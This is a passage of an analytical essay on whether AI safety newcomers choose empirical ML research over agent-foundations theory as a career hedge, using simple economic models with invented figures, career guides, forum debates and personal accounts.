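80,000 Hours similarly tells people who want empirical safety jobs to become very good software engineers first, usually by working at a large technology company or a promising start-up. It adds that a strong software engineer could apply for some of these jobs straight away, even with no background in machine learning. People who can reproduce a typical ML paper in a few hundred hours already have job options outside safety research, and Google DeepMind's safety team has said it would probably want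 to interview them for research engineer roles.

Suppose the graduate in the invented example from Lazear's model already had 8 units of machine-learning skill from an earlier job and only 3 of mathematics. Two years of experiments that taught her nothing new would leave her worth 7.5 to an AI company. Two years of theory could raise her mathematics to 8 and make her worth 8 to either employer. Theory would then be the better hedge, provided that her engineering skills did not decline in the meantime.

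The result is the opposite for a mathematics graduate. If she arrives with 8 units of mathematics and 3 of machine learning, experiments could raise her machine learning to 8 and give her an outside option of 8. Theory work that added nothing to her skills would leave her outside option at 6.5. The second premise is therefore strongest for people who are good at mathematics and new to machine learning, and weakest for experienced engineers and established ML researchers who move into safety.

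People who can already program still learn from safety work. The organisations that MATS interviewed see fellowships as a place to develop research taste, the ability to spot promising directions and decide what to do next without constant guidance. They also learn from fellowships what a candidate can do, which a programming test cannot measure. But a fellow who mainly carries out her mentor's project may get a lot of practice at implementation and little at choosing experiments, and that difference matters more as AI systems take over implementation.

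### How long the skills keep their value

AI systems now do much of the programming that made experimental research good preparation for other jobs, so this experience may be less useful as a fallback by the time a researcher needs it.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) compared how much two AI models helped people with a typical piece of ML engineering. Participants had eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing model further training. METR randomly gave each of them either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 to help. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. The result shows how quickly AI tools can change the amount of human work in this kind of task, but because the study was a pilot comparing two models, it doesn't show how much the participants' own skill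 still mattered.

METR's broader tests gave similar results. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. The length of task that models can complete with 50% success has been doubling about every 3.6 months. On a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, the best public models reach 27 hours. Many of a junior research engineer's tasks in her first months on a project are shorter than that.

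Models are weaker where success is hard to check. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving at evaluation design too. METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 as borderline above its bar, while models from a year earlier were clearly below it. A researcher who relies on her judgement to stay employable may have only a few more years than one who relies on her code.

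Working faster does not necessarily make researchers less valuable. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) discusses a METR investigation into the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. It found that the company's AI capabilities had advanced about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that automation was probably the main reason the faster pace had lasted. Cotra estimates how much faster the company's researchers must be working to produce that result.

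Capabilities depend on both computing power and methods, so for overall progress to double, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes labour and computing power for experiments. If these two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so researchers must do four to nine times as much work. Ideas also become harder to find, which brings Cotra's estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally estimate twelve.

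In a model like this, if every researcher becomes ten times as productive while staff numbers and computing power stay fixed, hiring one more researcher adds about three times (√10) as much progress as before. On that reasoning, experience with ML experiments could become a better fallback as AI improves.

The calculation assumes that AI speeds everyone up equally, but the people who hire researchers doubt that it does. Those MATS interviewed said senior engineers get much more out of AI tools than junior ones. Experienced engineers notice and correct the AI's bad designs, while junior engineers often accept the code and end up with a mess that someone has to rewrite. The interviewees expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years, and expected to need more people with the research taste and strategic judgement to direct AI systems.

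At the time of the interviews, technical teams still mostly wanted what MATS calls iterators, researchers who quickly run experiments on an established agenda. Most of the technical organisations expected connectors, who create new lines of research, to become more valuable within two years. This could help an imaginative theorist, who has practice deciding what to study, but it would help her less if employers want that judgement only from people who know how current models behave.

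These are forecasts from a small group, and nobody has checked how accurate such forecasts are. When a reader asked how a similar 2024 MATS report had held up, a team member replied that they had not formally assessed it but thought its main categories still made sense. METR's results from a year after the interviews fit the expectation that routine implementation would lose value first.

A theorist who hoped to fall back on writing proofs, in finance or at an AI company, has the same problem as an experimenter who hoped to fall back on writing code. Computers can check proofs, as they can code, which makes mathematics well suited to reinforcement learning, and in 2026 AI systems solved famous problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades. A model could probably now prove many results like the one by Harwood and colleagues on reward-maximising policies, once somebody had stated the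 question precisely. Deciding which definition of an agent is worth proving things about is harder to automate, because no program can check whether the choice was good.

Governance researchers may be less exposed, at least where their work depends on personal trust. The interviewees described building relationships across party lines and judging political timing as skills people learn by doing. Conceptual researchers who mostly write papers have less of this protection.

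Automation therefore narrows the career advantage of experimental work over theory, but it is too recent to have affected most of the choices behind the shift to empirical research. Someone who took up interpretability in 2020 could expect her programming skills to stay scarce for years. A graduate choosing in December 2026 has much less reason to expect that, whether or not newcomers have begun to choose differently.

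## How a fallback job can change the choice of agenda

A better fallback job can lead someone to choose experiments even though she thinks theory is more important. A small model, with invented dollar figures and probabilities, illustrates how much more important theory would have to seem for her to choose it anyway.

### The model

Suppose the graduate is choosing between empirical work and agent foundations. Her safety career survives with probability q, which for now is the same in both tracks. While it lasts, she earns w a year and does work whose importance she values at I a year. I is a sum of money, the pay she would give up each year in order to do that work. If the career ends, she earns her fallback pay, F. The expected value of a year in either track is

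q(w + I) + (1 − q)F

With the subscript e for empirical work and t for theory, she chooses empirical work when

q(wₑ + Iₑ) + (1 − q)Fₑ > q(wₜ + Iₜ) + (1 − q)Fₜ

Putting the importance terms on one side and the money on the other gives

q(Iₜ − Iₑ) < q(wₑ − wₜ) + (1 − q)(Fₑ − Fₜ)

and dividing by q gives

Iₜ − Iₑ < (wₑ − wₜ) + ((1 − q)/q)(Fₑ − Fₜ)

The left side is how much more important she thinks theory is, and she chooses theory only if this exceeds the right side. The right side has two terms: the pay gap inside the field, and the hedge, which depends on the gap between the fallbacks and how likely she is to need one.

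Suppose both tracks pay the same, q is 0.7, and her fallback job would pay $300,000 a year after experiments and $120,000 after theory. The threshold is (0.3/0.7) × $180,000, or about $77,000 a year. At that level, a 70% chance of an extra $77,000 of perceived importance offsets a 30% chance of earning $180,000 less, since each comes to about $54,000. If theory seems worth only $50,000 a year more to her than experiments, she will choose experiments.

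The model assumes that she takes the fallback only if her safety career ends. This makes sense only if she values the safety job, counting both its pay and its importance, at least as much as the fallback. In the example, she might earn $200,000 in the safety job and value its importance at another $100,000. If she valued the job at less than $300,000 in total, she would do better to leave as soon as she had the skills.

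A fallback of $300,000 is generous for someone who has spent two years running experiments. If experiments raised it only to $180,000, the threshold would drop to about $26,000. The threshold also drops if she has moral objections to the fallback job. The best-paid fallback is often capabilities work, and 80,000 Hours' *How to get good at something useful*, a chapter of its career guide, warns that a job at a leading AI company might add to the risks from AI. If she would pay $100,000 a year to avoid such work, her $300,000 fallback is worth $200,000 to her and the threshold is $34,000.

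### Who has most reason to hedge

The hedge matters most to people who start with weak options, such as a mathematics graduate who can't yet program. An engineer who could get a $260,000 job even after two years of theory has a much lower threshold. With equal pay and a $300,000 fallback after experiments, the thresholds are:

| Fallback after theory | q = 0.5 | q = 0.7 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
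| $120,000 | $180,000 | $77,000 | $20,000 |
| $260,000 | $40,000 | $17,000 | $4,000 |
| $300,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The hedge also matters less when the career is more secure. For the mathematics graduate, raising q from 0.7 to 0.9 in both tracks cuts the threshold by about three-quarters. Her choice depends on how secure she thinks the career is at the time, so a newcomer who overestimates the risk of losing her funding will hedge more than she needs to.

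A fallback job can influence people who never take it. Suppose 100 graduates face the choice in the first row of the table at q = 0.7, and each thinks theory is worth $50,000 a year more. All of them choose experiments. About 70 then stay in safety for as long as they want, and nothing in their careers shows that a job elsewhere influenced them. A low rate of departure from the field is therefore poor evidence against hedging.

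A good outside option can also raise a person's pay while she stays in her job. Etienne Wasmer models this in *Interpreting Europe and US labor markets differences* (2003), where workers choose between general and specific skills and bargain with firms over wages. A worker's pay is a weighted average of what she produces and what she could expect if she left, and a general skill raises both. If the two have equal weight, improving her prospects elsewhere by $10,000 a year adds $5,000 to her current wage.

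In the model of the graduate's choice, that extra $5,000 is higher pay now, so it belongs in w. Fellows on a fixed stipend cannot bargain for higher pay, so this matters mainly for staff at AI companies.

Wasmer also proves that workers favor general skills more when jobs are easy to find, because a portable skill is worth little to someone who would spend a year looking for an employer who wants it. If the result carries over to AI safety, the hedge should be stronger when technology companies are hiring quickly than when they are cutting staff, even if advertised salaries stay the same.

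Experiments are the better hedge in AI safety only because many other employers train neural networks. In other fields, experimenters can have the less portable skills. To illustrate the contrast between specific and general skills, Wasmer compares European workers to experimental physicists attached to a university team, and American workers to economists who keep raising their outside options.

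### Risk aversion and short horizons

So far the graduate has cared only about averages, but most people also dislike risk. In *Social Protection and the Formation of Skills*, Estevez-Abe, Iversen and Soskice (2001) use this assumption to explain why workers in different countries learn different skills. They argue that a portable skill is the best insurance where neither employers nor the state protects workers against losing a job.

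A standard way to represent risk aversion is to assume that each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, so that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income. Suppose the graduate values the empirical job at $300,000, counting importance as if it were pay. With a fallback of $300,000 as well, she is equally well off whatever happens. Theory offers a 70% chance of $300,000 plus some extra importance, x, and a 30% chance of $120,000. She is indifferent when

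0.7 ln(300,000 + x) + 0.3 ln(120,000) = ln(300,000)

which makes x about $144,000. Risk aversion has almost doubled the threshold.

A short planning horizon works in the other direction. The basic model treats the safety career and the fallback as if they covered the same years, but in practice the fallback comes later. Suppose that she plans over H years, that her funding is certain for the first two, and that the career then continues with probability q. If pay is equal, the threshold becomes

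(1 − q)(H − 2)(Fₑ − Fₜ) / (2 + q(H − 2))

The threshold is the fallback income she expects to lose by choosing theory, divided by the number of years she expects to spend in safety. If q is 0.7 and the gap is $180,000, the threshold is $70,000 for a thirty-year plan, $57,000 for ten years and $32,000 for four. If she looks only two years ahead, it is zero, because a fallback would help only in later years.

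Many people in AI safety plan over short periods. In the May 2026 interview *Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice*, Todd cites an estimate by Jack Clark of Anthropic of a 60% chance that AI research will be automated by the end of 2028. A graduate who believes this may give little weight to a job she might need in 2032.

She would also struggle to guess what that job would pay. *ML safety research advice* warns that ML engineering skills will become less relevant as AI systems get better at the work, which would shrink Fₑ. Todd thinks that automating part of a job often raises wages first. He describes an economic model from the research group Epoch AI in which human wages rise tenfold even after AI matches people at everything, then crash years later. On that view, the fallback could become very valuable for a few years and then worthless. Someone who wanted to save money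 before the crash might care about it more than the formula implies.

Short timelines can push a person toward experiments for a different reason. If she thinks safety research can help for only a few more years, theory that needs ten years to mature will seem less important to her. That lowers Iₜ, so her choice reflects a belief about the work. Two people with the same short timelines could both choose experiments while hedging less than their predecessors did.

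### Job security

The probability of keeping a safety career, q, may differ between the two tracks. Theorists have fewer employers and depend more on small grants, so their q is probably lower. This gives people another reason to choose experiments, even if the fallbacks are identical.

To see it on its own, let both tracks have the same pay and the same fallback, F. The value of a track can be rewritten as F + q(w + I − F), the fallback plus the chance of getting something better. She then chooses empirical work when

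Iₜ − Iₑ < (qₑ/qₜ − 1)(w + Iₑ − F)

Suppose q is 0.8 for experiments and 0.6 for theory, she values the empirical job at $300,000 in total, and her fallback is worth $120,000 either way. The threshold is one-third of the $180,000 difference between the job and the fallback, or $60,000. This involves no hedging, because her choice doesn't affect her fallback.

Career advice often gives both reasons together. *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, a 2022 guide, calls theoretical work "much riskier" than ML-focused work. It says theorists build fewer transferable skills and have less credibility outside the alignment community, both of which lower F. It adds that the infrastructure for theory is only starting to be built, which mostly lowers q. A reader who chose experiments on this advice might be hedging, looking for a secure job in safety, or both.

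The two causes call for different remedies. Estevez-Abe and colleagues distinguish employment protection, which makes layoffs less likely, from unemployment protection, which maintains a worker's income after a layoff. In their account, people will learn skills that only one firm values if they can count on keeping the job. Workers with skills that a whole industry values need less employment protection, because they can find a similar job if they lose theirs. They need enough income to wait for a suitable job instead of taking the first one outside their trade.

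The listed organisations in agent foundations employ eight people, so the field is close to being a single firm, even though its skills can in principle be used at more than one employer. A theorist who loses her post may not find another, so income while she waits for another theory job may be worth much less to her than a longer grant.

A five-year grant raises qₜ, while paying a former theorist to retrain as an engineer raises Fₜ. In the basic example, retraining that lifted her fallback from $120,000 to $260,000 would cut the threshold from $77,000 to $17,000, even if her grants did not get longer. *An asset theory of social policy preferences* argues that people who have invested in specific skills want insurance because losing their job would cost them more. By that argument, theorists have more reason than experimenters to want long grants or paid retraining.

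Wasmer (2006), in *General versus Specific Skills in Labor Markets with Search Frictions*, concludes that workers invest in general skills where turnover is high and jobs are unprotected, and switch to job-specific skills once employment protection is strong enough. If this applies to research, hedging should be more common among people on four-month fellowships than those with permanent posts.

### A fallback already in hand

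A good fallback can also make someone more willing to try theory. This insurance effect follows from Curello and colleagues' result on fallbacks that a person keeps no matter what she chooses.

Under the job-security formula, with a fallback of $120,000 in both tracks, theory had to be worth $60,000 more to make up for being less secure. If the graduate already has engineering skills that would get her $260,000 either way, that extra amount falls to about $13,000. With a $300,000 fallback it is zero, because losing the safety job would cost her nothing, and she can choose the work she finds more important however insecure it is.

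In practice, an engineer's fallback probably differs a little between the tracks, so both effects apply. If q is still 0.8 for experiments and 0.6 for theory, and the fallback after experiments is $300,000, a newcomer with a $120,000 fallback after theory needs theory to be worth $120,000 a year more. An engineer with a $260,000 fallback after theory needs it to be worth only about $27,000 more. Theory is much less risky for the engineer, who already has the ML skills that give the newcomer a reason to choose experiments.

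Rising demand for ML engineers could therefore move people in both directions. It strengthens the hedge for newcomers who have yet to learn the skills, and it gives better insurance to people who already have them. Its effect on the whole field depends on how many people of each kind are choosing an agenda and how close they are to the threshold, since an engineer who thinks theory is a waste of time will not take it up just because she has a good fallback job.

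The insurance a fallback job provides also weakens over time. Estevez-Abe and colleagues point out that people keep up most skills by using them, so a worker who concentrates on specific skills lets her marketable ones decline. If the engineer's fallback after theory fell by $20,000 for every year she spent proving theorems, it would drop from $260,000 to $160,000 after five years. With q at 0.7 in both tracks, her threshold would have risen from $17,000 to $60,000. She might then return to experiments even if her view of theory hadn't changed, unless she had kept programming for part of each week.

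### Skills first, theory later

If having a fallback makes theory safer, a newcomer who prefers theory might do well to build engineering skills first. Suppose the mathematics graduate thinks theory is worth $40,000 a year more than experiments. This is below her starting threshold of $77,000, so the rational choice is experiments. Two years later she values theory just as much, but her fallback after theory has risen to $260,000 and her threshold has dropped to $17,000, so it is now rational for her to move to theory.

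Some common advice fits the first half of this plan. In *AGI safety career advice*, Ngo says that most people who have decided to work on alignment and aren't already ML researchers should put empirical skills first. He thinks they can pick up many of the conceptual foundations along the way, and that coding matters more than advanced mathematics for getting started. But he is mainly explaining how to become useful in alignment, and does not present the skills as insurance for a later move into theory.

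The first stage may not need two years. 80,000 Hours suggests that 3 to 12 months of intensive study or a portfolio project can be enough to learn a skill and prove it to employers. Its guide describes Bilal Chughtai, who had done well in mathematics and left a doctorate in cosmology after one week. He took a job that improved his programming, studied machine learning on the side and, after several fellowships, joined Google DeepMind to work on interpretability. His career shows that a mathematician can acquire the skills, but he used them for experiments, so it is weak evidence about whether people go on to theory.

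There is also a case for doing theory first. 80,000 Hours notes that people trained in mathematics can move into economics, physics, biology or machine learning, while people trained in those fields find it hard to move into mathematics. Theory also takes longer to learn than ML implementation, according to Gleave. A graduate who puts theory off may lose mathematical fluency that she could not easily recover, but she could still learn to program at thirty. This argument is strongest for someone who could learn to program quickly after losing a grant, because her fallback options are better than her current skills suggest.

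Postponing theory has other drawbacks. *Should young EAs really focus on career capital* argues that the most general preparation is probably not the best for any particular path. It also recommends estimating how likely a plan is to turn out as intended. That estimate is especially important here because the plan is worth much less if she never makes the second move.

People who take a job to prepare for more valuable work often never switch to it. *The career and the community* describes a trap in which people keep building career capital, the skills and connections that open up later jobs, without ever using it. *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* describes a similar risk for people who build skills for a couple of years and never switch to the most valuable work, because it is easy to persuade yourself that your current job is helping. It adds that this can happen even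 at companies that claim to focus on safety.

The model also includes a financial reason. After two good years, the graduate may earn $100,000 more in empirical work than in theory. Her threshold is then $117,000, the pay gap plus the remaining $17,000 of hedge, so her $40,000 preference for theory now falls far short. The skills that gave her a fallback have also made it harder for her to choose theory. Her opinion may change too, once her colleagues, mentors and papers are all in interpretability.

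For someone with a stronger preference for theory, whether to build skills first can depend on how likely she is to move to theory later. Suppose she thinks theory is worth $100,000 a year more to her than experiments, enough to choose it even now. Compared with staying in experiments, starting theory immediately gains her 0.7 × $100,000 − 0.3 × $180,000, or $16,000 a year, which is $160,000 over ten years. Building skills first gains her nothing for two years and then, if she moves, 0.7 × $100,000 − 0.3 × $40,000, or $58,000 a year, which is $464,000 over the same ten years. Building skills first is therefore better only if her chance of moving is above about a third.

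While the field is growing, having would-be theorists start with experiments would reduce theory's share of researchers, even if all of them later moved to theory as planned. McAleese estimated 21% annual growth for technical staff. At that rate, and if nobody left, about 32% of researchers would have joined within the past two years. If every would-be theorist spent their first two years on experiments, theory's share would be about a third lower than if they had all started with theory, so a share of 10% would become about 7%. The share would be lower still if some of them never moved to theory.

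## What researchers and career guides say about fallback options

The third premise of the career-hedge claim is that newcomers, like the graduate in the model, respond to differences in fallback jobs. The most direct evidence is what people in the field say about their own and each other's choices, and the advice newcomers read before choosing.

### The 2024 argument over interpretability

In October 2024, a forum post comparing interpretability with the space race started a long argument about why so many people work on interpretability. The space race took 4.4% of the US federal budget at its peak, and landing a rocket on a chosen part of the Moon takes much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city. Similarly, the writer argued, interpretability grew because of commercial incentives, since AI companies could use it to find inefficiencies in their models and build better products.

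One commenter agreed that commercial incentives shape a lot of safety work, sometimes without the researchers noticing, but doubted that the commercial value of interpretability results draws much money to the field. Another wrote that interpretability does more than any other alignment research to train someone as a standard ML engineer. They were "quite confident that a non-trivial fraction" of young alignment researchers were going into it because it also gave them career capital for ordinary ML jobs.

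The doubter replied that this could mean two things. They were sceptical that Anthropic and Google DeepMind fund interpretability in order to train future commercial staff. They found it plausible or even likely that many people enter interpretability to build skills and might later move to something else, including well-paid jobs, but called this "a pretty different argument with very different implications" from the one in the post. Only the second reading describes a career hedge. If a company stopped caring about interpretability's commercial value, the incentive described in the post would disappear, but newcomers would still learn skills that other employers want.

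The commenter who had raised career capital meant that it influences both applicants and companies. In their view, many people want to do interpretability research because the skills transfer to very well-paid ML jobs. They said companies also like to sponsor internships and junior posts in the area because they know how to judge the work and expect some hires to move into capabilities work. The doubter thought Anthropic might deliberately hire junior interpretability researchers for this reason, but did not believe Google DeepMind did. If companies do hire this way, they create more junior posts in interpretability, and the field becomes more experimental even if no applicant considers a fallback.

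A third participant thought incentives toward capabilities explained only a small part of interpretability's popularity. They knew of no major advance in capabilities that had depended on it. They argued that people choose it because they can make progress on well-scoped projects with fast feedback, whereas most of the alternatives that might help with very advanced AI are "utterly soul grinding" to work on. This was a reply to the post, and it doesn't rule out the career-capital argument, because someone can still learn to write good ML code by studying a method that has never improved a commercial model. The two estimates are also compatible, since a "non-trivial fraction" of newcomers could be one in ten.

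None of them gave figures, and the commenter who was quite confident did not say how they knew. Another commenter had spoken to a fair number of people who joined the field to work on interpretability, and thought its main attractions were that it is easier to understand than other alignment work, offers cleaner projects and sounds less weird to an academic. Those conversations are better evidence than a general impression, though they depend on what newcomers will admit to a stranger in the field they want to join. The post's writer accepted that these attractions and career capital might be the main causes.

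Another commenter asked whether the causation ran the other way. People who already enjoy ML engineering, or have done it for a living, may choose interpretability for that reason. They would have good outside options whatever they chose, and an observer could easily mistake those options for their motive.

Observers may also guess wrong about researchers' motives. The post's writer thinks interpretability receives far more effort than its promise justifies. Anyone who believes that needs to explain why so many clever people work on it, and self-interest is an easy explanation. The exchange shows that well-informed people in the field find hedging a believable motive, as one of the sceptics conceded, but it provides little evidence of how common hedging is.

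### What career guides tell newcomers

Career guides are better evidence of what newcomers hear. In its current review of technical safety careers, 80,000 Hours mentions fallback jobs only in passing. It lists as the first drawback that the path can be very competitive to enter, then adds in brackets that people who get in are well paid and have "lots of backup options". This applies to all technical safety research, including theory, so a reader could take it as a reason to choose AI safety over, say, global health, but not as a reason to choose experimental work over theory.

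An older review of the same path said the usual first step was a PhD in machine learning, which would also open up jobs in AI policy, applied AI and earning to give (taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary). The path therefore had "good backup options" for anyone who later decided against technical safety. These options depend on the subject of the degree, since a theorist with a doctorate in pure mathematics would not have the same options in applied AI. The reviewers had by then advised more than 100 people on this path, so they probably knew some of the concerns those people had.

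The current 80,000 Hours review also says that technical researchers might have a fallback within AI safety. If technical research turns out to be intractable, they might be able to move into governance, where technical training and industry experience are useful and most people lack them. Newcomers who start with governance theory gain neither, so people who are unsure which field they prefer have a reason to start with technical work, regardless of salaries at AI companies.

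The review warns that there are fewer jobs in theory and suggests leading empirical research first as one possible route into it. It doesn't explain this order, which would equally suit someone who wanted engineering skills as insurance and someone who thought that experience with real models makes for better theory.

Of the guides, Charlie Rogers-Smith's *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* comes closest to recommending the hedge, because it advises some readers to choose a research topic partly for the jobs it keeps open. Rogers-Smith calls theory much riskier, partly because it builds fewer transferable skills. He advises people who can't decide between a PhD and an engineering job to do research for a while. As long as they "stay away from theory-heavy research topics" and eventually do enough ML engineering, he says, the research will look good to engineering employers.

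But the jobs he has in mind are mostly in AI safety. His guide sends engineers to the safety teams at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and to Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, though it also discusses Google Brain and Facebook's AI laboratory as places to build skills. Someone who avoids theory to become an engineer on an alignment team is hedging only to the extent that she is also considering the other employers.

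Rogers-Smith has no strong view on which type of alignment work is most valuable. Since most people think both types include good work, he recommends choosing by personal fit, and he suggests that anyone who might be good at theory test it, despite the risk. But a reader who takes his advice not to worry about which type matters more may be especially open to hedging. If she thinks the two are equally important and would enjoy them equally, even a small difference in fallback jobs is enough to decide her choice.

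His guide could also steer readers toward experiments even if they never think about fallbacks. For empirical work, it lists papers to reproduce, courses to take and the standards that particular employers apply. He begins the part on theory by apologizing that he doesn't know much about it, and he writes that he doesn't "really know" four more times as he explains how to test one's fit and get started. He expects some people to think the guide does more harm than good because it pushes readers toward or away from theory. A newcomer who finishes the guide with a clear plan for learning ML and a vague one for theory will probably follow the clear plan.

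In *AGI safety career advice*, Richard Ngo also recommends hands-on work, though he doesn't give fallback jobs as a reason. He tells junior researchers to assume that conceptual research is useless until somebody turns it into code or theorems, and that they will have to do this themselves. The main exception is threat modelling, which means working out how advanced AI could lead to catastrophe. Senior researchers may be able to think about solutions at a high level because years of experiments have given them good intuitions. He predicts that junior researchers who start with this kind of high-level thinking will end up doing work that isn't useful.

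This argument doesn't depend on technology companies hiring former safety researchers. It is also compatible with work on agent foundations, where researchers do prove theorems. Ngo thinks alignment theory is worth pursuing because a few principles often explain a huge range of phenomena, and he points out that the motions of the stars once seemed unrelated to events on Earth. He is not optimistic about any particular theoretical agenda, but he thinks even partial success could be very important. In his view, success seems to require exceptional mathematical ability, a thorough grasp of ML theory and good philosophical judgement. A newcomer who doubts she has all three might choose experimental work for that reason alone.

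A newcomer who read Ngo in 2023 could take up experiments without thinking about a fallback, while one who read Rogers-Smith could make the same choice partly to have one. The guides are also less independent than they look. Ngo, Adam Gleave and Rohin Shah all gave feedback on Rogers-Smith's guide, and 80,000 Hours thanks Rogers-Smith, Gleave and Shah for help with its review. When several guides recommend learning ML first, their agreement partly reflects the opinion of one small group of friends and colleagues.

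Neither guide also includes data on what its readers went on to do. Many people who read that theory is riskier had presumably already decided to do machine learning. The warning could have changed the field only if it reached people who would otherwise have chosen theory.

### Newcomers and experimenters on their own choices

A recent graduate raised the question of fallback jobs in reply to an article encouraging people to work on interpretability. The graduate knew Python and wanted to start on some of the easier open problems at once, but hesitated to commit because they worried about job security and their chances of success. They asked whether other engineering jobs would still be open to them if they gave all their time to interpretability and the area did not progress.

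This is good evidence for the third premise. The graduate brought up the fallback unprompted and before choosing, so it can't be a justification made up afterwards. But they feared that interpretability was so niche and research-heavy that it might not help them get technical jobs or a place in further education. They also feared that they would never learn to deploy software or build anything outside the notebooks researchers use for small experiments, and they wondered whether to do heavy engineering work first.

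This kind of hedge leads away from interpretability and into an ordinary software job. It doesn't bring anyone into agent foundations, which the graduate did not mention, and it may keep some people out of safety research altogether. The career-hedge claim depends on newcomers believing that experimental work gives them better outside options than other safety research does, and at least one newcomer doubted that interpretability offered good ones.

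Tan (2024), a more experienced researcher, had similar doubts. In *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, he explains why he was leaving mechanistic interpretability after six months for work that relies less on any theory of how networks are built. In passages he cut from the essay, he wrote that he wasn't sure interpretability had taught him much about training, fine-tuning or evaluating language models, or about writing fast code for large experiments. It had taught him habits of mind, such as not fooling himself, which he valued but didn't count as concrete skills. He also thought work on one popular interpretability method was unlikely to interest anyone outside the big companies except other interpretability researchers. He warned that he was generalising from a sample of one.

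In the essay itself, Tan does not list transferable skills among his reasons for changing direction. He says that the methods had produced disappointing results, that AI products now consist of much more than the single networks these methods examine, and that he lacked the motivation to improve the mathematics. He wanted to learn about models' goals and beliefs. His case shows that a researcher can notice which skills his work is teaching him and still give other reasons for changing direction. Because he moved from one kind of experiment to another, his case can't show how he would have weighed experiments against theory.

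Other accounts are mostly about fit and curiosity. *How I made my career choices* describes about a year and a half of trying different kinds of work. The writer went from a PhD in AI safety to a MATS fellowship, briefly led an independent research group and then worked at two safety organisations. The aim throughout was to be a technical safety researcher and to find out which work was most enjoyable. Each move was to another position in AI safety. A fallback outside the field may not seem very important to someone who can change jobs that easily within it.

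*My AI safety independent research engineer path so far* describes a software developer's move into AI safety. The developer became interested in the field in 2018 but doubted being suited to it, and decided to switch only in 2022, while still uncertain about common claims regarding AI and about how much one person could contribute. The developer calls the decision difficult and attributes this to doubts about the problem itself, even though software companies were hiring long before the switch and such a fallback should make someone bolder.

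According to 80,000 Hours, Neel Nanda, now a prominent interpretability researcher, passed over quantitative finance and a master's degree in mathematics for a year of internships at three organisations with different approaches to AI safety. The internships convinced him that he could make a career of AI safety, and he then took a job at Anthropic working on interpretability with Chris Olah. If a trading firm would have hired him after that year, he had little need for ML skills as a fallback.

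*Engineering AI safety and a small town in India* describes a newcomer's reasoning that looks more like hedging. The writer is drawn to the engineering and research for their own sake but isn't confident that artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as people across most tasks) will arrive soon. The writer expects to lose little by being wrong about the timing but to have a lasting regret if they ignore safety, and says this difference influences the decision more than any belief that such AI is imminent. The loss might be small because engineering skills stay useful if the danger never comes, and because the writer would have enjoyed the work anyway.

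These people chose to publish their stories and may differ from those who didn't. People who hedged also have reasons to keep quiet about it. Funders and safety organisations want people who care about the problem, so an applicant gains nothing by saying she picked her topic in case she needed a job in another field. Some people may not realise that having a fallback influenced their choice.

Ruling out hedging would therefore take many posts that don't mention it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 30% of newcomers were hedging and one in five of those would admit it in a public post. Only 6% of posts would mention it, and someone who read ten would have a 54% chance (0.94¹⁰) of finding no mention. If 60% were hedging, the chance would still be 28%. An anonymous survey of a whole fellowship cohort would reduce both problems, but it would miss motives that people don't recognise in themselves.

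People in AI safety talk openly about money when deciding what to do. Rogers-Smith tells readers considering a PhD to ask themselves whether they would feel a lot better making a lot more money, and notes that engineers would probably earn upwards of $100,000. This advice is about immediate pay rather than fallback options, but it suggests that people find it easier to discuss self-interest while making a career choice than when explaining it later. The requests for advice that newcomers send to career advisers may therefore reveal more about this motive than the essays established researchers write about how they got started.

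### Theorists on working without a fallback

If fallback jobs matter, theorists should be worse off for lacking one. MIRI closed its agent foundations team in 2024. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, one of the team's researchers reported having been out of a job for a little over a month and not yet having secured any funding. The discussions that led to the closure, and then applications for grants and jobs, had taken up much of the researcher's working time in the first half of the year.

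The researcher then mostly stopped looking, "for my own sanity & happiness", and went back to thinking about the most important things. One possible source of money was a page where readers could pay for the research directly, but the researcher didn't expect it to become the main one. The work evidently mattered more to this person than a secure income.

The account shows how damaging it is to lose a post in a field with very few posts. It is weaker evidence about outside options, because the researcher was looking for jobs as well as grants but doesn't report what other employers offered. Well-paid work may have been unavailable or just unattractive. An interpretability researcher whose team closed would also spend months on applications, but she would have more places to apply.

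*My research agenda in agent foundations* explains why its writer doesn't work on something else in alignment. Part of the reason is that theory is their comparative advantage, and part is their whole view of how the future will go. Yet the writer also thinks that one more person would generally do more good by helping to slow down AI than by joining agent foundations. Even a committed theorist, then, chooses work partly on personal ability and not only on beliefs about which work matters most. Someone with less unusual talents could weigh a fallback in the same way.

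Both writers had already accepted the risks of theory, so neither can speak for the people who turned it down. A mathematician who wanted to work on agent foundations but chose interpretability because she might need another job would appear in the field's records as an interpretability researcher. If she wrote about her career, she could truthfully explain why she enjoys it without mentioning that reason.

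## Changed beliefs about which research matters

The main alternative to the career-hedge explanation is that researchers took up experiments because they came to think experiments matter more. If that were the whole explanation, the field would look much the same even if no technology company wanted to hire people who can train neural networks.

### The argument from deep learning's success

Companies build advanced AI by training large neural networks on more data with more computing power, without first working out what intelligence is. Ten years ago it was reasonable to doubt that this would work. A general theory of agents seemed promising to researchers who expected advanced AI to need new ideas, because the theory would apply to whatever people eventually built. Findings from experiments on the neural networks of the time might not have applied to those later systems.

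The doubts lasted for years, even inside AI companies. In *What just happened?*, Ngo (2026) recalls that Jan Leike gave DeepMind's safety team a talk in 2019 arguing that human-level AI might be about six years away. Ngo, who worked there at the time, thinks almost nobody else at the company was sympathetic except Shane Legg, a co-founder. Leike's date was too early, but he was right that progress would be faster than nearly everyone expected.

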